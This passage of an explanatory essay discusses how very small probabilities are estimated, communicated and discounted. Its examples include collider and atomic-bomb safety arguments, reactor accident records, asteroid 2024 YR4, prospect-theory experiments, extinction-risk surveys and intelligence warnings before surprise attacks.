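|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 65 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.00065 |

Ord and colleagues think it would be overconfident to choose a value below 0.15% without a substantial argument. The long list of conditions seems to provide one for a figure well below that, but it can't justify the extreme numbers that physicists have sometimes offered. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), nobody had published odds for a black-hole disaster, but the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference. The overall probability could be that low only if the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the chance of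 disaster given a flaw, were also below 10^-40, and no human argument is that reliable.

CERN also changed its main argument for the collider's safety. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 review relied on black holes evaporating, while the 2008 review relied on cosmic rays. CERN's policy committee called the new case "proof". The change gave the physicists a second argument, but it also suggests that the first was less conclusive than they had claimed.

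Kent's main complaint is that physicists called their upper limits on RHIC's risk reassuring when they had seriously underestimated how bad even a small chance of destroying the Earth would be. Some of the limits were based on the Moon's survival, since cosmic rays should have destroyed it by now if a dangerous collision were likely. The true risk may be zero, but someone who relies on the limit alone should ask whether a risk of that size would be acceptable. CERN's main limit for RHIC was 1 in 50 million over ten years, which Kent converts to 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Brookhaven's reviewers said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

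*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warns that the habits of ordinary research are a poor guide to catastrophic risks, because scientists sensibly ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right. When the idea is that an experiment will destroy the world, even a one-in-a-million chance is too high to ignore.

### Igniting the atmosphere

According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Edward Teller told colleagues at Berkeley in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear chain reaction in the air. A 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, explained why it would not. A reaction could spread only if burning nitrogen produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. They found that the losses were always greater, even though they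 chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. At around 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

Bethe (1946), who had led the project's theoretical division, added an independent check. An atomic bomb heated the surrounding air to about a million degrees, but carbon at the centre of an ordinary star took millions of years to react even at about 20 million degrees. Bethe called this evidence supplementary because scientists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars also depended on theory.

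None of this produced a probability. But in 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop if the chance of igniting the planet was greater than three in a million. He reportedly told her that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have given such a number. When he contacted Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the number, because Compton never corrected her account.

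The physicists had calculated a margin of safety. To turn that into a probability, someone would have to estimate the chance that their physics was wrong by more than the margin. The Castle Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of two to four. An error that size would not matter at the temperatures real bombs produced, where the margin was many powers of ten, but it could have eliminated a margin of 1.6.

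### Checking a calculation against the record

Nobody can check a one-in-a-billion estimate against experience, but estimates of nuclear reactor accidents are easier to check. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and completed in 1975, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It used fault trees, which calculate the chance of a disaster from the chances of smaller failures.

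By the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The study's rate implied fewer than one core melt in that time. Although the comparison depends on what one counts, five cores melted, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima.

| What one counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the study was right |
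|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all power reactors | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 | 4% |
| Melted cores, all power reactors | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |
| Accidents, light-water reactors | 2 | about 11,000 | 1 in 5,500 | 11% |
| Accidents, American reactors | 1 | about 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 | 16% |

The second row makes the study look worst, but its 0.1% assumes that the five cores melted independently, and one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. Defenders of the study prefer the last two rows, because Rasmussen's team had analysed two American light-water reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. They add that operators have made many improvements since Three Mile Island. Critics reply that one can always find a reason to leave out a reactor after it has failed. Some would also count earlier reactors where only a little fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966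 and two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including these gives eight melted cores, or about 1 in 1,800.

All the rates in the table are about four to seven times the study's estimate. With so few accidents, only the second row is strong evidence against that estimate. The rows share most of their accidents, so their evidence cannot be added together. The study probably understated the risk for reactors worldwide, but the record is much less clear about the American plants it was meant to describe.

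A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis had reached a similar view in 1978, before any of the three accidents. It couldn't say whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. The fault trees were better at showing which failures mattered. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

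### An asteroid that missed

Some small probabilities deserve a good deal of trust. Lottery operators rely on odds of one in many millions because the process is simple and they have watched many draws. Asteroid forecasts also use a well-tested model. Astronomers have used the laws of gravity to predict the paths of many asteroids, and each new observation tests the prediction. Since 2008 they have spotted several small asteroids hours before impact and correctly predicted roughly where they would strike. Sceptics of AI catastrophe forecasts often complain that there is no comparable model of the danger.

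In late December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning two days after the probability passed 1% (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). NASA's published probabilities then rose for three weeks and fell sharply within a few days.

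| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | above 1% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The probability rose because new observations narrowed the asteroid's possible positions, not because anyone had made a mistake. Those positions on the day can be pictured as a line in space, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on a line 1.27 million kilometres long, the chance of a hit is 1%. If more observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Further observations usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the probability then falls almost to zero.

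A rise is therefore common, but nobody should expect one for any particular asteroid. Of 100 asteroids that each have a 1% chance of impact, about 32 would still have the Earth on their line when the line had shrunk to that length. One of those would hit, and the probabilities for the other 31 would later drop towards zero, as 2024 YR4's did. If astronomers knew in advance that a probability would rise, they should already have published a higher one.

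The possibility of model error hardly affects a probability as large as 3.1%. Even if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the orbital calculation was flawed, and a flaw made impact certain, the probability would rise only to about 3.2%. The January 2025 alert was a false alarm by the definitions used for the informant's warnings, but the astronomers were right to raise it on the evidence they had.

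The Moon remained a possible target. *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) reports that by June 2025 its chance of being hit had reached 4.3%. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but in February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed it, even though it was very faint. The asteroid is now due to pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) states that the new observations rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

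## How do people judge small probabilities without a calculation?

The astronomers who tracked 2024 YR4 could use a model to calculate its chance of hitting the Earth. Most people who hear a warning have no such model, and their reactions to small risks can look inconsistent. The same person may pay too much to insure a phone and then live on a flood plain without flood insurance. Psychologists attribute part of the difference to how the person learned about each risk.

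### Reading about a risk

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to compare gambles, whose odds they described in full, with sure gains or losses. The students chose as if they had replaced each stated probability p with a weight w(p):

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

This is the weighting function of cumulative prospect theory. If δ were 1, every weight would equal its probability. For losses, the value that best fitted the students' choices was 0.69. A 1% chance of a loss then has the weight

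w(0.01) = 0.0417 / 1.051 ≈ 0.040

so the students reacted to a 1% chance as if it were about 4%. (If a gamble has several possible losses, the theory applies the formula to the chance of losing at least a given amount.)

| Stated chance of a loss | Weight in the decision | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8 |
| 1 in a million | 0.007% | 72 |

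These weights describe choices, so a student who treats a 1% chance like a 4% chance may still know that it is 1%. The theory also allows for people being less than twice as upset by a loss twice as large. With both effects included, someone would pay up to about $26 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is only $10, which is the most that would be worth spending on protection under the cost-loss rule.

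The last two rows are extrapolations, because the lowest probability in the experiment was 1%. In the original 1979 version of the theory, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them, and that the curve is irregular near zero.

### Living with a risk

People learn about many risks without ever seeing a number. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared learning about risks from stated figures with learning about them from experience. In one of their problems, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. One group read these figures. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced, before making one choice that counted. The sure loss was the choice of 64% of those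 who read the figures, but only 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

Small samples explain much of it. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, and seven or eight presses of one button will often miss an outcome that comes up 10% of the time. Rarer events are easier still to miss. Suppose 100 people each sample a 1% risk fifty times, or live for fifty years on land with a 1% yearly chance of flooding. The chance that any one of them never sees the event is

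0.99^50 ≈ 0.60

About 60 of them will therefore see no flood. About 31 will see one, which makes the risk look like 2% a year, and the other 9 will see at least two. Their experience matches the true risk on average, but if they judged by experience alone, most of them would underestimate it and a few would greatly overestimate it.

*Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) summarises evidence that experience often influences choices more than a stated probability does, even when people have both. It also cites a review of research on natural hazards, which found that personal experience strongly affected how people saw a risk, while the likelihood of a disaster hardly mattered. Hertwig and colleagues suggested that doctors and patients may disagree about vaccines for this reason. A patient reads about a rare side effect, while a doctor has given the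 vaccine many times without seeing it.

It is less clear that people underweight the rare events they do see. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined studies with more than 70,000 choices and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience. Some of the gap remained when sampling error was almost absent, but its size depended on features of the problem, such as whether one option was safe. Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig (2016) gave the same people both described and experienced problems and accounted for what each person had seen. They found that people were less sensitive to probabilities when learning from experience, which does not mean that they underweight every rare event. People also tend to overweight extreme outcomes in both settings, so someone who has lived through one terrible flood may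 fear the next more than the statistics justify.

### Gambling with extinction

None of these experiments included a loss that ends the game. Maier and colleagues designed one that did and paid 157 people to make 100 choices each. A safe choice gave a 50% chance of winning 1p. A risky choice gave a 47.5% chance of winning 10p and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could win nothing more. In one version, players kept their earlier winnings after extinction, and in the other they lost them.

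The best strategy for the first version follows from the cost-loss rule. A risky choice wins 4.25p more on average than a safe one, so it is worth a 5% chance of extinction only if the player's future winnings are worth less than

4.25p / 0.05 = 85p

This holds only for the last 44 choices, so a player should choose safely 56 times and then take the risk every time. In the second version, the best strategy is to take more risks at the start, when there is little to lose, and become more careful as the winnings grow.

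People's choices followed both patterns, but they were too cautious in the first version, where 23% of players reached the end without extinction, compared with 10% under the best strategy. In the second version, 57% reached the end, compared with 67% under the best strategy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

So people do not always neglect extinction, at least when they know the odds, practise first and play for small sums. A 5% risk is also much larger than most risks that people are warned about. Maier and colleagues describe another experiment, by Perfors and Van Dam, in which a rare disaster wiped out a player's winnings but did not end the game. Players' choices depended on more than the chance of disaster. They were too cautious when only the riskier gamble could lead to disaster, and too bold when both gambles could.

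Human extinction also differs from the game because nobody can practise for it. People who judge mainly by experience will tend to give it too little weight, though a frightening description may lead them to give it too much.

### Vivid outcomes

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome with either a 1% or a 99% chance of happening.

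| Outcome | Median payment at 1% | Median payment at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 99-fold increase in the probability of the shock raised the amount people offered to avoid it by less than half. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so people offered roughly 70 times too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, meaning that people react to how bad an outcome would be and barely consider how likely it is.

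Fear may be only part of the explanation. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) pointed out in *Valuing Money and Things* that $20 is easier to multiply by 1% than an electric shock is. People may be insensitive to the probability of anything without a price. Either explanation is troubling for warnings of catastrophe, because catastrophes are usually both frightening and hard to price.

### Percentages or odds

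How researchers ask people for a probability can greatly affect the answer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate short-range forecasts) estimated threats to humanity. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates.

The first survey asked for percentages. A follow-up then asked people from the same sample to fill in a value for X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of each event. It also showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including these:

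- 1 in 2 that a fair coin lands tails
- 1 in 300,000 that a person dies from lightning at some point in their life
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes US president

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second set of answers was lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, or almost six orders of magnitude.

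The usual explanation is anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards numbers a person has just seen. A percentage scale prompts whole numbers between 1 and 99, and the list of examples prompts much smaller ones. In a further test reported in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger's team removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger said they might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might only have meant that the risk was very low.

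The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. People may also have taken the examples as a hint that their first answers were too high. A better experiment would show low-probability examples to people answering in percentages and examples of only common events to people answering in odds.

The experiment also does not show which answers were closer to what people believed. The organisers' survey of graduates also asked when humanity would go extinct, and the median answer was the year 2500. If the yearly risk were constant, a 50% chance of extinction by then would mean about an 11% chance by 2100, which is higher than either of the other estimates. The relative size of the risks was much more stable. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second.

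Well-informed people can also use percentages loosely. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about AI and that the chance of it causing human extinction was around 15%.

The effect may be smaller on the tournament's own forecasters. In the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, which ran the tournament, argued that most experts already held considered views and that superforecasters were more used to probabilities. The superforecasters' answers offer some support, since their median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01%, so the percentage format did not keep them above 1%. But another commenter pointed out that the effect on the public was six orders of magnitude, so experts could react a hundred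 times less strongly and still change their estimates by a factor of 10,000. By September 2024 Karger's team had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters.

### What words leave out

Intelligence services often use a fixed scale of phrases instead of numbers. NATO's scale has five, and the lowest, "highly unlikely", covers everything below 10%. An analyst using it has to describe a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in a million in the same words, although the first is 10,000 times as likely. The lowest phrase on the American scale, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so no phrase on that scale covers a risk of 1 in a million.

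These scales work reasonably well for questions about whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold, but they are much less useful when a 1% chance is enough to justify action. The informant's warning raised the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1.6%, enough to justify protection, but both figures fall under "highly unlikely". Adding more phrases would not help much, since laypeople describing low surgical risks typically could not find a different phrase for each range.

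Readers also interpret the phrases inconsistently, even with the scale in front of them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people NATO's scale and an imaginary intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that an outcome was "unlikely", some that its chance was 10% to 40%, and some read both. Their interpretations matched the scale better when the report included numbers, with or without the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) compared four formats with 924 people, using the American scale, and according to Mandel and Irwin, putting the numbers next to the words worked best. But Mandel and Irwin also cite a study of the side effects of a cancer treatment, in which readers overestimated the risks much more when they saw a word such as "common" beside the figure than when they saw the figure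 alone.

Analysts have some reason to prefer words anyway. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) studied how readers judged forecasters who had given an event a low probability. Forecasters who had used numbers seemed more credible than those who had used words if the event happened, but less credible if it did not. Since most improbable events do not happen, analysts who describe low probabilities in words will usually seem more credible.

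### Better ways to ask

Odds and frequencies avoid the strings of zeros that make small percentages hard to read. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. A reader can easily mistake 1 in 10,000 for a larger risk than 1 in 1,000, but is less likely to misjudge the same two risks written as 1 in 10,000 and 10 in 10,000. The paper also suggests giving the same risk in more than one format.

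Every format for stating a probability affects how large it seems. People generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%". This may partly explain the results of the extinction survey, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested. If 0.1% sounds small and 1 in 1,000 sounds large, a person who wants to say "very unlikely" will choose a lower probability when answering in odds.

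Frequencies are not always easier to understand than probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood weather forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), researchers asked Dutch doctors to imagine 100 patients with oesophageal cancer and certain other characteristics. The doctors found this very hard or impossible because the disease was so rare in the Netherlands. They also struggled with imaginary lotteries and with marking probabilities on a line from 0 to 1. On a line 10 centimetres long, a risk of 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of a millimetre from zero.

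Comparing a small probability with known risks gives people a sense of scale. Karger tried this with his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She thought stings were probably more dangerous and changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

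One success is weak evidence, and in the extinction survey a similar list may only have replaced one anchor with another. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* notes that researchers had systematically studied lists of comparison risks for communicating risks, but not for obtaining estimates. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which participants estimate how likely rare events are. The events have known frequencies, so the researchers can check the answers. After a few hundred participants, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate estimates than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the difference would persist.

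*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a forum discussion, suggests asking forecasters only to compare how likely events are. A forecaster might say whether an engineered pandemic is more likely than a large asteroid impact without estimating the probability of either. The stable ratio between the public's two extinction estimates modestly supports this approach. But people can use a ranking to decide how much to spend on protection only if it includes some events of known probability.

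Splitting the question into steps replaces one very small probability with several larger ones that people find easier to judge. If each of three steps has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. Errors multiply too, so a forecaster who says 20% at every step gets a total eight times the correct one.

People's estimates also depend on how the question is split. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked people for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of 92%. But splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the estimate from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of 8%. Listing more ways for a disaster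 to happen tends to raise the total, while adding more steps that must all occur tends to lower it. There is little evidence that either method makes estimates of very rare events more accurate. A forecaster can still try both, and if one total is 1 in 50 and the other 1 in 50,000, she should report the disagreement along with any single number.

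## Why are warnings that prove right discounted?

An accurate probability does no good if the people who hear it don't believe it or don't act on it. Before the surprise attacks of 1941 and 1973, and before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, people gave warnings that proved right. The recipients had reasons to doubt those warnings, and some of the reasons were good.

### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the country could have been so unprepared after so many warnings.

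Some of the warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor identified it as a target. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack there, but naval intelligence did not believe it. In March two air commanders in Hawaii wrote that the most dangerous threat to Oahu was an air attack launched from carriers. In October codebreakers translated a message in which Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report where ships were moored. On 27 November Washington sent the fleet a "war warning", but the likely targets it listed were in the Philippines and South-East Asia.

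Wohlstetter explained the failure with two terms from radio. Signals are evidence of what the enemy will do, and noise is the much larger mass of evidence that is irrelevant or suggests something else. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so its request to Honolulu did little to distinguish a planned attack from routine spying. Other intelligence suggested that Japan might attack Siberia or the Panama Canal, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. No single office had all the signals. Some Americans later suspected President Roosevelt of letting the attack happen, but Wohlstetter blamed poor organisation, according to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

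Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, most American officials expected Japan to start a war, but somewhere else. Earlier alarms had come to nothing, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would attack a country it could not defeat. The army commander in Hawaii was more worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easy to bomb. When radar operators reported a large group of planes on the morning of the attack, the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California.

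Grabo worked for 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), she thought that commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet at Pearl Harbor if analysts had judged in early December that there was even a 10% chance of an attack. Under the cost-loss rule, that chance would have justified dispersing the ships, because doing so would have cost far less than a tenth of what the attack destroyed. But an analyst who gave Hawaii 10% might have had to give the Panama Canal as much and the Philippines more, and the United States could not have kept every base on full alert for months.

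### The October war, 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather, but for years it had relied on a theory, later known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory was based on good secret intelligence and had once been correct. But in late 1972, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the aircraft.

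Several people saw signs that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel in October 1973. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. In the first days of October a junior Israeli intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that a large Egyptian exercise might be hiding preparations for war, but his superior did not pass the report on. The Soviet Union then began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Israeli military intelligence could not explain the flights, yet on 5 October it still called war unlikely. That night an Egyptian informant, Ashraf Marwan, told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come the next day. Israel began a general mobilisation only hours before the attack.

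Marwan and others had also warned of a war in the spring. Military intelligence had called that unlikely too, but the army's chief of staff had prepared for one anyway, at considerable expense, and no attack had come. By October, the sceptics therefore had a better record than those who had warned of war.

Most of Israel's army were reservists, so a full mobilisation took much of the workforce away from their jobs. Israel's leaders also feared that mobilising would provoke a war or make the country look like the aggressor. They were counting on their intelligence service to warn them at least 48 hours before a war, so when it reported that war was unlikely, the expense seemed unnecessary. The analysts discounted the warning because of what they believed, Siman-Tov's superior did so in choosing what to report, and the leaders did so in how they responded.

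### Ukraine, 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments published much of what their intelligence services had learned. A former US Defense Intelligence Agency officer writes in The Cipher Brief that American assessments identified the likely invasion, its timing and ways it might unfold. The head of the CIA flew to Moscow to confront the Russians with the warning. The British government publicly described a plan to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv.

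Several European governments and intelligence services remained doubtful, although they could see the same Russian troops in satellite photographs. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. France's chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. Many Europeans also remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Russia had also gathered a large force near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then withdrawn part of it.

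Differences like these can lead to very different forecasts from the same evidence. Suppose two services see evidence that is 20 times as likely if Russia is going to invade as if it is bluffing. Before seeing it, one put the probability of invasion at 20% and the other at 2%.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio the service accepts | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 83% |
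| 2% | 20 | 29% |
| 2% | 5, because it distrusts the source | 9% |

A service in the last row has taken the evidence into account. It may have been wrong about the 2%, wrong to distrust the source, or wrong to treat 9% as if it were zero.

The French were right that the war would be ruinously expensive for Russia, but they wrongly concluded that Russia's leaders would see this and hold back, much as American planners in 1941 thought Japan would not start a war it was bound to lose. Grabo calls this "mirror-imaging", the assumption that foreign leaders will behave as we would. Many American officials made a different mistake, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

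Governments that believed the warning also did much less before the invasion than after it, when they imposed the most serious sanctions and sent most of the weapons. The former officer regards this as a failure to act on a good warning. That is only partly fair, because governments hoped to deter Russia by threatening sanctions, and they could not threaten sanctions they had already imposed. He contrasts the governments with the company where he then led the intelligence team, which moved its staff in time, but moving staff is much easier than changing a country's foreign policy.

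### How evidence is explained away

Analysts with a firm theory can dismiss a great deal of evidence if they take it one piece at a time. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance of war and then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, which raises the probability to 83%. But any one alone raises it only to about 6%. If she explains away the first sign and returns to 2%, then does the same with each of the others, she can dismiss all five without ever thinking war likely.

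The calculation holds only if the signs are independent. A single exercise could have explained most of what the Israelis saw on the Egyptian side, so they were right not to count every troop movement as full, separate evidence. The exercise could not explain the Soviet flights, so those deserved much more weight.

Analysts become more attached to a theory once they have published it, which Grabo calls "pride of previous position". Davis's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. For a year, American analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. They rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it. The CIA later adopted linchpin analysis, in which analysts write down the assumptions a forecast depends on and the events that would show it to be wrong. In 1973 an Israeli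 analyst using this method would have had to ask what Egypt might do if it decided to fight without the aircraft.

### False alarms that were not mistakes

People also grow used to warnings. Between the autumn of 1939 and the spring of 1940, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. An officer in German military intelligence kept telling the Dutch military attaché in Berlin the planned dates, and according to Grabo, these warnings were valid when he gave them. But after so many dates had passed without an attack, the French and Dutch did not alert their forces for the one that came on 10 May.

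It is reasonable to trust a source somewhat less after a false alarm, because unreliable sources produce many of them. But a source who correctly reports a planned attack has made no mistake if the enemy then postpones it. If the enemy's forces are still in place, the danger may not have fallen. The Dutch needed to know why each date had passed without an attack, and they could not learn that by counting failed warnings.

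### When acting is costly and doubting is safe

An expensive response justifies a higher action threshold, but it is no evidence that the danger is small. People confuse the two when they would find a warning inconvenient to believe. Davis (2003) thinks something similar happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public record suggests to him that intelligence agencies warned of a major attack by al-Qaeda inside the United States, and that many responsible officials received the warning and believed it. The government still did not take precautions on the scale the threat called for. Some observers, he writes, call this an "inconvenient warning", because top officials accepted the danger in principle but were unwilling to pay the political and economic costs of acting. (Davis allows for officials later remembering their own foresight too generously.)

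An official's personal incentives can differ from the country's. The Cipher Brief's contributor notes that an official who acts on a false warning suffers visible losses of money and reputation, while one who ignores a true warning can usually share the blame with predecessors and colleagues. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a measurement, but such incentives would lead officials to require a higher probability before acting than the cost-loss rule recommends.

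Analysts have a similar reason to stay with the majority, since being wrong alone may damage their careers, while nobody in particular is blamed for a mistake everyone made. Grabo writes that anyone who disagrees with senior colleagues and recognised experts faces strong pressure to conform, even in organisations that claim to welcome dissent. Siman-Tov was a lieutenant contradicting the head of military intelligence, and the engineers who opposed launching Challenger had to contradict their own managers.

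Even people who take a warning seriously may wait for more evidence because nobody has agreed how much is enough. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that people cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, "which is usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Governments can agree on a trigger in advance, like the astronomers' 1% threshold for asteroid warnings. Davis recommends that policymakers help choose the signs to watch for, so that they recognise their own reasoning when the signs appear. Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the trigger, because otherwise each official can assume that another will.

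### Why some surprises will always succeed

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, because every remedy creates new problems. A more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive. Planning for the worst case is expensive and may provoke the enemy. An organisation can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. Israeli military intelligence created such a post after 1973, and Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023.

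Grabo rejects this pessimism, noting that before a failure there have nearly always been significant signs that people ignored, misread or did not present convincingly. This shows that particular failures were avoidable, but Betts could accept that and still expect other failures. Analysts who learn from one surprise can reduce the chance of the next, but attackers also study past attempts and adapt.

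Davis accepts that some attacks will come as a surprise and wants governments to prepare for that. He compares a government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can limit the damage with better locks, outdoor lights and an alarm. These measures cost money, so the homeowner still has to decide which of many unlikely dangers to prepare for.

### Clarke and Eddy's tests

As a senior White House counter-terrorism official, Richard Clarke warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy studied experts who correctly predicted disasters and were ignored. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. From these cases they derived 24 factors for recognising future Cassandras. Clarke's summary in Big Think groups the factors under four headings.

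| What to examine | What suggests a sound warning that people may ignore |
|---|---|
| The person warning | A recognised expert who relies on data, feels a personal duty to speak up and has typically never predicted a disaster before |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible, they have other priorities, or they cannot follow the technical argument |
| The issue | It is complex, has never happened before, would require enormous changes or sounds ridiculous |
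| The critics | They dismiss the warning without finding fault with the data, or somebody is paying them |

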